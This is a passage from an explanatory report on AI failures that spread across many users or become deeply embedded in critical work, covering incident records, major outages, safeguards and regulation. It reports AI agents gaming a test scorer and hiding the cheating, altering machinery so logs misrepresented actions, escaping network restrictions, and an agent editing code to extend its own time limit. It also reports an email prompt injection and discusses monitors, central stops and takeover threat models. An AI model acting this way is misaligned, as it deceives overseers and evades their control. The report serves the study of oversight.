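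Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning and actions. System documentation identifies the exact model and version and any recent changes. Tool information covers what the agent's tools let it do, such as make purchases or change a database, and how it got access to them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the non-sensitive parts of this information, with private details removed from the logs, and that companies keep fuller records for investigators.

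One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a genuine request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A fix for one of these problems might not solve the other.

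The exact model version is particularly useful for detecting breadth because investigators can use it to connect incidents at different organisations, but reports do not always include it. In late October 2026, agents run by a testing company, Trajectory Labs, attempted exploits on the website of the research group Epoch AI (Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database). Epoch did not name the models in its account because it had not verified which ones were involved.

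Companies also have to keep their logs long enough. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations. Meta took 44 days to discover a fault. A company that took that long with a 30-day limit would have lost the logs from the first two weeks. Longer storage would preserve them but put more of users' private information at risk.

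These records would help explain an agent's behaviour, but they would not directly show how far people's work depended on it. Four more fields would help separate breadth from depth:

| Field | Thousand email firms (invented) | Hospital admissions (invented) | Instagram takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies affected | 1,000 | 1 | One chatbot; up to 20,225 people |
| Time to notice | Weeks | Minutes | 44 days |
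| Time to restore normal work | Minutes | Hours or days | Up to five days |
| Was manual work possible? | Yes | No | Unknown |

The field for copies should also include how many were running, so readers can calculate a rate. When one copy serves many people, as Meta's chatbot did, the record should give the number of people as well.

Time to restore should end when normal work resumes, not when a company announces a fix. Instagram accounts were reportedly still being hijacked a day after Meta declared the problem solved, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The five days in the table run from 31 May, when Meta discovered the problem, to 5 June, when it said in a letter that it had secured all the accounts.

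The question about manual work is the easiest to answer too optimistically, because a manager may sincerely believe that staff could take over. A record should therefore state whether they did, and what share of the usual work they completed. Databases could also accept reports of failed drills. If a hospital switches off its admissions system for an hour as a test and the clerks cannot place a single patient, a report would record when the loss of skill was discovered, even though nobody was harmed.

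## What happens when a system is both widespread and embedded?

A hospital whose admissions system fails can send ambulances to its neighbours or borrow their clerks, but only while the neighbours are working normally. If every hospital in the region runs the same system and it fails everywhere at once, no hospital can take another's ambulances or lend it clerks.

Suppose a region has ten hospitals, and each admits 100 emergency patients a day and has room for 15 more. Each hospital's system is down one day in 100, and a hospital that can't admit a patient sends them to any other with room. The table shows how many patients a year no hospital could take.

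| | The ten systems fail independently | All ten fail on the same days |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can admit 80 patients a day by hand** | Almost none | 730 |
| **Staff can't admit anyone by hand** | About 130 | 3,650 |

Every hospital has the same number of bad days in all four cases. Losing the manual fallback adds about 130 stranded patients a year if the failures are independent, and sharing a fault adds 730 if staff can still work by hand. Together they add 3,650, more than four times the sum of their separate effects. When one hospital fails alone, the other nine have 135 spare places for its 100 patients, but there are no spare places when all ten fail at once.

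A shared system may fail less often than ten separate ones, because its supplier can spend more on testing. But if staff can't work by hand, the shared system would have to fail about 28 times less often to strand as few patients.

### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest documented case of such a failure involved Falcon, a program that CrowdStrike sells to watch computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, then crash again when they restarted. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

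The CrowdStrike update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm its failure would do.

CrowdStrike released changes to Falcon's own code in stages, starting with its internal test systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The July update was a different type, which tells the existing code what new threats to look for. The company relied on an automatic validator to check these updates, and a bug in the validator let the faulty one through. CrowdStrike has since added more stages and checks when releasing them.

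Falcon was deeply embedded in an unusual way. It had enough control over each computer an airline needed to stop that computer from starting, even though the airline didn't need security software to check in a passenger and could probably have managed without it for a day. A manager listing the systems the airline couldn't work without might have left Falcon off the list.

### Why some organisations took longer to recover

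CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that hadn't yet installed it. Waymo could call its cars back during the San Francisco power cut because the cars could still receive commands, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix.

According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, someone therefore had to repair each computer by hand unless the organisation's administrators could automate the job. Two days after the failure, CrowdStrike published instructions for a Microsoft repair tool that ran from a USB drive. Technicians needed a working Windows computer to prepare the drive and a separate recovery key for each machine with an encrypted disk. If an organisation kept those keys on a server that had also crashed, it would have had to repair the server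 first.

If each repair takes 15 minutes, 10,000 computers need 2,500 hours of work. Fifty technicians working at all times would finish in about two days, while ten would need more than ten days. If a firm normally hires extra technicians from a contractor, the contractor's other customers might want them in the same week.

Work can remain disrupted even after the computers are running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large US airlines recovered sooner. Delta said that its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes, which left a backlog to clear. Microsoft and CrowdStrike disputed Delta's account of who was to blame and said that Delta had turned down their offers of help.

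By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The 1% shortfall is within normal weekly variation. But the count includes machines that never crashed, and it doesn't measure how many cancelled flights or appointments organisations still had to make up.

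### Two outages in November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many of Microsoft's online office services failed around the world. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, could not reach their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

The cause was a defect in a July update to the servers through which users connect. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines, where the defect was milder. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months, until three conditions coincided: some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the email servers, and North American usage was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) wrote that its servers could normally handle all three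 together.

A standard safeguard then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the service sent its traffic to the next working one, which had the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If total traffic had stayed the same, the rest would have faced more than five times their usual load. Servers that came back online failed again under the backlog of traffic. Microsoft couldn't quickly undo the change with its normal tools because the update was months old, so its engineers had to write a new update.

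The outage also hit Defender, Microsoft's security product, and Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices. Ticong (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause*, reports concern that critical security alerts might not reach customers. A company that relied on Microsoft for everything could have lost its email, meetings and some security warnings on the same afternoon.

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Its communications network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance flights. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

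The trouble began when a technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router, a device that directs traffic on a network, in El Dorado, Arkansas. An earlier attempt, on 21 October, had failed. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA told lawmakers the technician forced the change through on 13 November despite a fault in the main fibre line, and that this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. L3Harris (2026) instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it. The three accounts could all be partly true.

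Controllers noticed the problem at once, but engineers took hours to find its source. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked two sites. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA had no independent backup, because its backup communications ran on the same network.

The FAA could still stop flights safely. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that planes already in the air landed using established procedures. Planes on the ground could wait there. Passengers were delayed for hours or days, but nobody had to fly without air traffic control.

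### What these failures can teach about AI

Nobody has attributed any of the three failures to AI. CrowdStrike's was an ordinary software fault, and Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. According to Roda, officials did not link the ground stop to the FAA's new AI system for planning air traffic, although the agency had extended the system nationwide only three days earlier.

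The failures are still informative, because their severity had little to do with how the software reached its results. Customers received the same update, backup servers shared a defect, and the recovery tools depended on what had failed. An AI system can have all of these weaknesses. If a hospital's admissions model fails and the hospital switches to a second copy, that copy may make the same mistake about the same patient.

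An AI fault could also be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious, but a model that sends patients to the wrong wards keeps running, and its answers can look normal. But an AI fault might be easier to repair. A company that provides a model over the internet can restore the previous version for all its customers at once, without anyone having to fix each computer by hand. That works only if the company still has a version without the fault and knows when the fault began. Microsoft's July defect shows how tools designed to undo recent changes can fail when the fault is old.

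### AI companies that depend on their own models

Inside the companies that develop AI, a system can become deeply embedded before it becomes widespread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also reported that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work.

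If AI writes three-quarters of the code and staff still write as much as they used to, the company produces four times as much code as before. The same reviewers then have a quarter of the time for each line. Anthropic predicts that if staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

Some staff at AI companies say they are already losing track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work, and that he barely looks at raw code. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read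 the output of the first. Goel and colleagues found that models tend to be lenient towards models that make mistakes like their own. A second copy is therefore a weak substitute for a person.

These remarks come from individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal to test how well staff understand their work. But AI companies have little commercial reason to advertise that their researchers don't read the code. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the code grew. That fits the remarks, though some of the extra code may have been simple enough to need less comment.

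It is less clear that these companies need their models to keep operating. Their researchers wrote code by hand a few years ago, and a training run can wait a month without anyone dying. AI is less deeply embedded in an AI company than in a hospital if depth is measured by how long the work can wait, but probably more deeply embedded if it is measured by the system's permissions and how many steps use it. Stopping is hard because a company that paused its agents would fall behind competitors that didn't.

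The consequences also reach beyond the company. If agents introduce a flaw into a model's training and nobody notices, every product built on that model inherits the flaw. The thousand email firms could then share a flaw that began in code no person had read. Bodkin and colleagues note that such flaws are expensive to remove, because the company has to retrain the model, and that some may be undetectable.

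### Could people lose influence without any failure?

Researchers disagree about how bad the outcome could be when AI is both widespread and deeply embedded. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that it could be catastrophic even if no AI system ever malfunctions or seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can replace people in all these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

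The argument is that once AI is embedded deeply enough for a firm or agency to run without people, it no longer has to listen to them. If this happens in nearly every institution, people can't turn to another one for help. For example, voters might ask the government to restrain companies, but a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to agree. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

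Michigan's unemployment agency is a small example of the first step. Once its software could find fraud and collect the money by itself, the agency could operate for almost two years without anyone answering the people it accused. But the case also counts against the second step, because federal officials and the courts eventually helped correct the agency. Those institutions did not depend on the same software and still had people who could listen to complaints.

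The oil comparison also has exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. Retired people likewise keep their votes after they stop working. People's influence would therefore depend on whether laws and elections could protect it after their labour had lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues think these protections would weaken too, because companies and AI systems would increasingly shape politics and public opinion. No country has yet tested this, so the argument describes a way people could lose influence but provides little basis for estimating how likely that is.

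### Slow adoption as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in what AI can do from its adoption, which depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators demand evidence and organisations fear the consequences. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will usually become widespread long before it is deeply embedded in critical work, and people will have time to learn from small failures.

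Good evidence supports this. The adoption study described earlier found that fewer than 6% of S&P 500 firms had AI performing tasks within their business processes by 2025. In December 2026, the head of the FAA told Congress that the agency's facilities still used floppy disks and paper slips. The FAA takes decades to replace its copper wires, so it is unlikely to give an AI system control of aircraft next year.

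But the brake depends on someone deciding to adopt the system, and a tool can become embedded without such a decision. For example, a supplier can add AI to software that a hospital already relies on. The CrowdStrike update reached millions of computers without a separate decision by each customer, and a new AI feature could arrive the same way.

Organisations also do little to prevent a shared failure by each being careful on their own. An airline can test a product thoroughly and find it reliable, but the main danger is that every other airline has bought it too. In the hospital example, each hospital loses only one day in 100 whether or not the failures coincide, so its staff would see no reason for alarm in its own records.

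AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption, since they have handed most of their coding to AI within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that programmers can test code easily, that AI research isn't safety-critical in the way surgery is, and that faster research improves AI's abilities without making hospitals adopt it any sooner. This reply is fair for hospitals but less convincing for the AI companies themselves, where a mistake that does no harm during research may spread to many users later.

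### Takeover from inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks a catastrophe could begin with AI taking over an AI company. According to Globaia's *The Risks*, she compared the incident with models' cheating on tests six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Her figure is an impression of how far the agents got along that route, not a 50% probability of a takeover. An AI company would be a valuable first target because its agents can already reach the computers and code that produce later models. Agents that gained lasting control there could influence the systems the company later deploys everywhere, which would spread their control from one company across the world.

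Parts of the incident beyond the break-in also support her reading. Globaia reports that the agents replaced part of the machinery that carried out their commands, so that a record could show one action while another took place. Of roughly 1,300 transcripts, only three to six show an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none of those agents did so. This is worrying for a company that relies on its agents to report one another.

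Other parts of the incident are evidence against this. The agents seem to have been pursuing a good test score, not lasting control of OpenAI. In *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), Cotra says that within four hours of starting their message board, the agents had a method that would cheat on any of the tasks. They spent the next five days looking for ways to hide the cheating from the scorer. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and it was able to shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing.

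The remaining steps to a takeover could be much harder than those the agents completed. The agents would have to pursue a goal that outlasted the test, keep running after staff tried to stop them, and avoid leaving evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust. The July incident broadly fits that conclusion.

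However, METR's assessment predates the incident by four months, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies also took part voluntarily and could withdraw without the public knowing. Cotra's strongest point may be that these agents were not trying hard to hide, and she doubts that people will get such a clear warning again before it is too late. If later agents hide better, a lack of further incidents would not show that the danger had passed.

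Cotra describes a sudden loss of control and Kulveit a gradual one, so they disagree less than they might seem to. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe might delay the gradual loss, which requires AI to replace people across most of society. It offers less protection against the sudden loss, which could begin at a single company that has already adopted AI quickly.

### Are breadth and depth really one problem?

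All three outages involved systems that were both widespread and embedded, so one could object that the distinction has little practical use and that breadth and depth are early and late stages of the same process. A popular tool becomes embedded as companies build other products on it, employers stop training people to work without it, and customers expect the speed it makes possible. Embedded tools also spread, because a tool that becomes essential at one firm will attract that firm's competitors.

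How widespread a system is and how deeply it is embedded need to be measured separately, even though one often leads to the other and the worst outcomes probably require both. Michigan's fraud software was deeply embedded, but in only one agency. Chatbots' invented legal citations have appeared in more than two thousand cases, yet any lawyer can stop using a chatbot tomorrow and look up precedents in a database.

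The distinction also predicts which step of oversight will take longest. A failure of breadth should be slow to notice and quick to fix, while a failure of depth should be quick to notice and slow to fix. Meta took 44 days to notice that people were using its chatbot to take over Instagram accounts, then about five days to secure them. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to recover. Two well-known cases can't establish a rule, and a crash is easier to notice than a stolen account however deeply the system is embedded. If, across many incidents, those that took longer to notice also tended to take longer to recover from, the objection would be much stronger.

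A manager who doesn't distinguish widespread AI from embedded AI would also miss a widespread system becoming embedded. If the thousand email firms all lay off the staff who answered customers, the number of assistants and their error rate stay the same. But a firm might then need weeks to hire and train new staff before it could switch its assistant off, and it would be competing for them with the other 999 firms.

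## Do the two sources of failure need different safeguards?

The two kinds of failure need mostly different safeguards. A better alarm would do little for the hospital, where nurses already notice a fault within minutes. The thousand email firms can already answer customers by hand, so a stock of paper forms would help them little. A measure that protects against one kind of failure can also make the other worse.

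### Pooling reports and sampling

In the earlier calculation, only one in ten of the owners who caught the wrong return period told the developer, so the developer had a 39% chance of hearing about it. If half of them reported it, that chance would rise to 92%, and the chance of two or more reports from 9% to 71%. A button for reporting mistakes could therefore help as much as persuading every owner to read five times as many replies.

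Pooled reports are only useful if they contain the right facts. The AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the intrusion to "an AI agent", although outside investigators counted about 700 agents. Someone searching the OECD's monitor for widespread failures could easily miss that entry. Companies may also withhold their records. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered questions from two members of Congress about the July incident without providing its logs.

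Sampling doesn't depend on anyone volunteering a report. One team reads a random selection of outputs from all the firms, and the number it needs to read is

Replies to read = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − pc)

Here C is the chance of catching the fault at least once, p is the share of replies that contain it, and c is the share of those replies in which the team recognises it. If 1% of replies contain the fault and the team recognises it in half of them, the team needs to read 598 replies for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That takes about 20 hours, whether there are a thousand firms or a million. A single firm would have to read every reply it sent for 15 days to have the same chance.

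Sampling works badly for rare faults. If one reply in 10,000 is wrong, the team has to read about 60,000 replies, which takes 2,000 hours. The team also has to know each shop's return policy to recognise a mistake, and it needs permission to read other firms' emails.

Automated monitors can read everything instead. OpenAI now continuously runs detectors that need little compute on its most capable models during training and testing. These pass anything suspicious to detectors that need more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it covers. But a monitor built from a model similar to the one it watches may overlook the same things.

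### Releasing changes in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a bad change by sending it to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, the update would have affected about 85,000.

Quiet faults can pass through the first stage unnoticed. Suppose the email assistant's developer tries an update on ten firms, and it makes each assistant misstate the return period once. The chance that any of the ten owners catches the mistake is about 5%, so the developer would need to check the first stage much more closely than ordinary use is checked. A longer trial helps only if the conditions that trigger the fault occur during it. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage, for example, did no visible harm for more than three months.

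Staging can protect embedded systems too. If neighbouring hospitals install an update in different weeks, those still on the old version can take ambulances diverted from one whose system fails. Staging delays the update at some hospitals, which matters most when the update fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

### A central stop

A central stop lets one decision halt every copy of a system. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

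The following month, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that monitors raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. Detection worked well, but the training run didn't then stop automatically as it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

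OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system of the same name that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitor sends the job's identity to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks its permission and refuses. OpenAI also says that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These are the company's own descriptions, and the September failure is a good reason to test such a stop regularly.

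If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again. That is sensible for research, which can wait. But if ten hospitals ran their admissions systems on a model behind a similar switch that worked 99.9% of the time, all ten would lose those systems at the same time, for about nine hours a year. A switch that let the model continue during a breakdown would avoid this, but then anyone could remove the protection by disabling the switch. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not its services to customers, so the outages would become dangerous if its design were copied for work that can't wait.

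A central stop also works only on the copies that its owner controls. Stan reports that experts doubt one switch could stop a large model running in data centres around the world. A developer also cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. People cannot rely on a limit that an agent can change, either. Passi and Singh describe an AI research system from Sakana AI that hit a time limit during testing and tried to extend it by editing the code.

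### Mixing different models

If the thousand firms used five different models, a fault in one model would probably reach fewer firms. But the gain is limited, because ten forecasters with the correlation that Begin and colleagues measured between model families would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Ghanem recommends measuring independence instead of assuming it from the vendors' names. For a model that does the work and another that checks it, the measure is

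Coincident-failure ratio = share of tasks where a flaw escapes / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate)

People measure the checker's miss rate by planting flaws independently of the builder. To test whether the builder and checker fail independently, divide the rate at which both fail by the product of their separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means they do. In the earlier example, where both failed on the hard tasks, the ratio was 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 5.

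A check that doesn't use AI can be more independent than a second model. For example, a short program could compare the number of days in each email with the shop's written policy. It would share none of the assistant's training data, and it would apply the same test to every email. But if the written policy were out of date, the program would approve replies that gave the same outdated number. Ghanem argues that people are still needed to decide what the rules should be, to answer for the result, and to stop the system as a last resort.

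### Practising without the system

Deeply embedded AI requires safeguards that let work continue without it. The most direct is to regularly do the work without the system, and airlines have some experience with this. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training because errors in manual handling had increased. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual skills, and had little ability to find out how often they flew by hand.

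The rules for US nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual test. These rules make practice measurable, but they count all time on the job rather than time spent working without automation.

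Suppose a hospital has 20 admissions clerks, and four at a time can run a shift on paper. Giving each clerk one paper shift a quarter would take five shifts, and matching the nuclear minimum of seven would take 35. The hospital could reduce the burden by having clerks practise on last week's patients, whose correct wards are already known. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular medical skills better than traditional clinical training. But a simulation can miss problems that a real paper shift would expose, such as a pharmacy that no longer accepts paper orders.

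The evidence that required practice preserves the ability to take over is incomplete. Recent flying predicts better manual landings, as described earlier, but pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and be better at it. Gan and Gan note that no existing study isolates the effect of changing how much people practise.

Retaining experts is another way to preserve skill. In Gan and Gan's invented example, an organisation could require enough expertise to catch at least half of all errors during any outage. The requirement would add no cost with the two weaker automatic checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it would raise total costs by about 15%.

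A simpler emergency measure is for staff to flag more work during an outage. If the staff with the best checker flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage, up from 21.5%. They would also have to investigate 200 false alarms in every 1,000 sound items instead of 50, which might be impossible in an emergency ward.

### Records, permissions and ways to undo mistakes

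Staff who have kept up their skills still need information to work from. A hospital could print its bed list every four hours for clerks to use during an outage, and keep it where the admissions system can't change it. To expose errors on ordinary days as well, the list would need some entries from people who have seen the patients, because a printout of the system's own data would repeat its mistakes.

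Narrow permissions and reversible actions limit what a system can destroy, and either would have protected PocketOS's database. They also help when AI is widespread, because they limit the damage each copy can do even if no one is watching it.

Neither safeguard is reliable alone. In September, an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in restrictions that OpenAI had meant to be complete. OpenAI also warns that approving or blocking single actions is not enough for agents that work for hours or days, because each step can look harmless while the whole task goes wrong. A delay is useful before an agent deletes a database, but it could be dangerous before an agent orders an urgent blood test.

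Ghanem proposes basing a system's freedom on how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, how quickly someone must act, how easily people can check the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. Cases are difficult when these criteria conflict. For example, moving a patient to intensive care is urgent, which favours letting the system act, but a mistake could be irreversible.

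### Tested exit plans

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, already requires financial firms to plan how they would stop using outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document, test and periodically review these exit plans, identify alternatives, and be able to leave a service without disrupting their business or harming service to clients.

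This is the closest existing rule to a direct remedy for depth, and it covers AI that a firm buys as such a service. But an exit can take months, so it won't help on the day of a failure. DORA therefore also requires continuity plans, which firms must test at least once a year.

A good exit plan for one bank can fail if other banks have the same one. If fifty banks plan to move to the same alternative supplier, that supplier may not have room for them all when the first one fails. DORA requires firms to consider their dependence on a few suppliers and lets European authorities supervise the most critical ones directly. A customer leaving an AI supplier also has to check that the replacement doesn't share the fault that made it leave.

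### Keeping reviewers able to check

Some safeguards try to improve the reviewer's thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately.

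But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment was also short, so we can't tell from it whether a reviewer would still think first after a year. Deciding first does preserve some independence because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. For the email firms, though, writing an answer before reading the assistant's would remove most of the reason to have an assistant, so it makes sense only for a sample.

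AI companies have a related problem when researchers approve code they haven't understood. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and question the team responsible. The team has to explain the work without AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Between them, the team members must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that.

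If the team fails, it must stop developing that work and hold back any dependent release until it fixes the problem. If it failed repeatedly, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

The auditors need only a sample to detect widespread ignorance. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. If the figure is 2%, the chance is only 18%, so audits are a poor way to find one dangerous change in a well-run team's work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. But no one has tested their proposal in a trial, and staff might pass an audit by studying the code the night before, even if they missed its flaws when they approved it.

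A manager can measure more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors. Each month, the manager could add a few wrong replies to an owner's queue and count how many get through. Gan and Gan recommend testing both with and without the automatic checker, since good results with the checker are weak evidence of what staff could do in an outage.

### Safeguards that conflict

A common response to an AI failure is to ask people to approve more actions, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that this can make them more complacent. A person supervising 20 agents that together make 600 requests a day might do better reviewing only the 12 riskiest, provided something else reliably catches problems in the other 588. If a classifier chooses the 12, it can miss the same dangers the agents miss.

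Hiring more reviewers may also move the bottleneck to the people who act on their reports. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of senior reviewers, who weigh the reports and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%. Each senior reviewer then had about 14 papers instead of 12. A company that hires people to read its agents' work could similarly overload the few with the authority to stop that work.

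Using several models multiplies the work of supervising them. A team that must read 598 emails to check one model must read 2,990 to check five equally well, which takes about 100 hours instead of 20. If the team still had only 20 hours, it would be slower to notice a fault in any one model. Mixing models therefore makes most sense where a simultaneous failure would be disastrous, as it would be for neighbouring hospitals. The email firms might be better off using one model and checking it closely.

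Practice without AI can harm people now. Suppose the hospital runs five paper shifts a quarter and admits about 27 patients in each, or 530 a year. If clerks send 3% of patients to the wrong ward and the system sends 1%, practice causes about 11 extra mistakes a year. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the ability to work by hand kept about 13 patients a year from being stranded at each hospital if the systems failed independently, and 292 if they all failed together. The case for practice is therefore much stronger when neighbouring hospitals share a system. At the nuclear industry's seven shifts a quarter, practice would cause about 75 extra mistakes a year.

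### What the law requires

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Kind of failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | 17 January 2025 | Financial firms must have tested plans for leaving critical technology suppliers | Depth, and breadth to some extent |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Breadth, for severe harm only |
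| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Breadth |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Breadth, for severe harm only |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Competent people must be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | Neither directly |

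The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines and starting dates for the two state laws. Both laws could help officials connect severe incidents at different companies. But a thousand wrong return periods would not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, which concerns events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. A reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time a company takes to understand what has happened. OpenAI, for example, took 23 days after its June alert to link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

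The AI Act's oversight rules focus on the person overseeing each system, who must know about automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people keep that competence once AI does the routine work. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, argues that the Act's idea of oversight rests on doubtful assumptions about people's judgment and what they can know. Other parts of the Act do more about widespread use, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform in practice and to report serious incidents.

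US regulators have long issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI because these technologies are new and changing quickly.

If the Commission used Article 93 to have a model withdrawn over a widespread fault, the withdrawal could also cause failures wherever the model was deeply embedded. The email firms could go back to writing their own replies that afternoon, but a hospital that admitted every patient through the model would need paper forms and trained clerks ready before the order took effect. Article 14 does not require continuity plans, though the EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires them of many hospitals.
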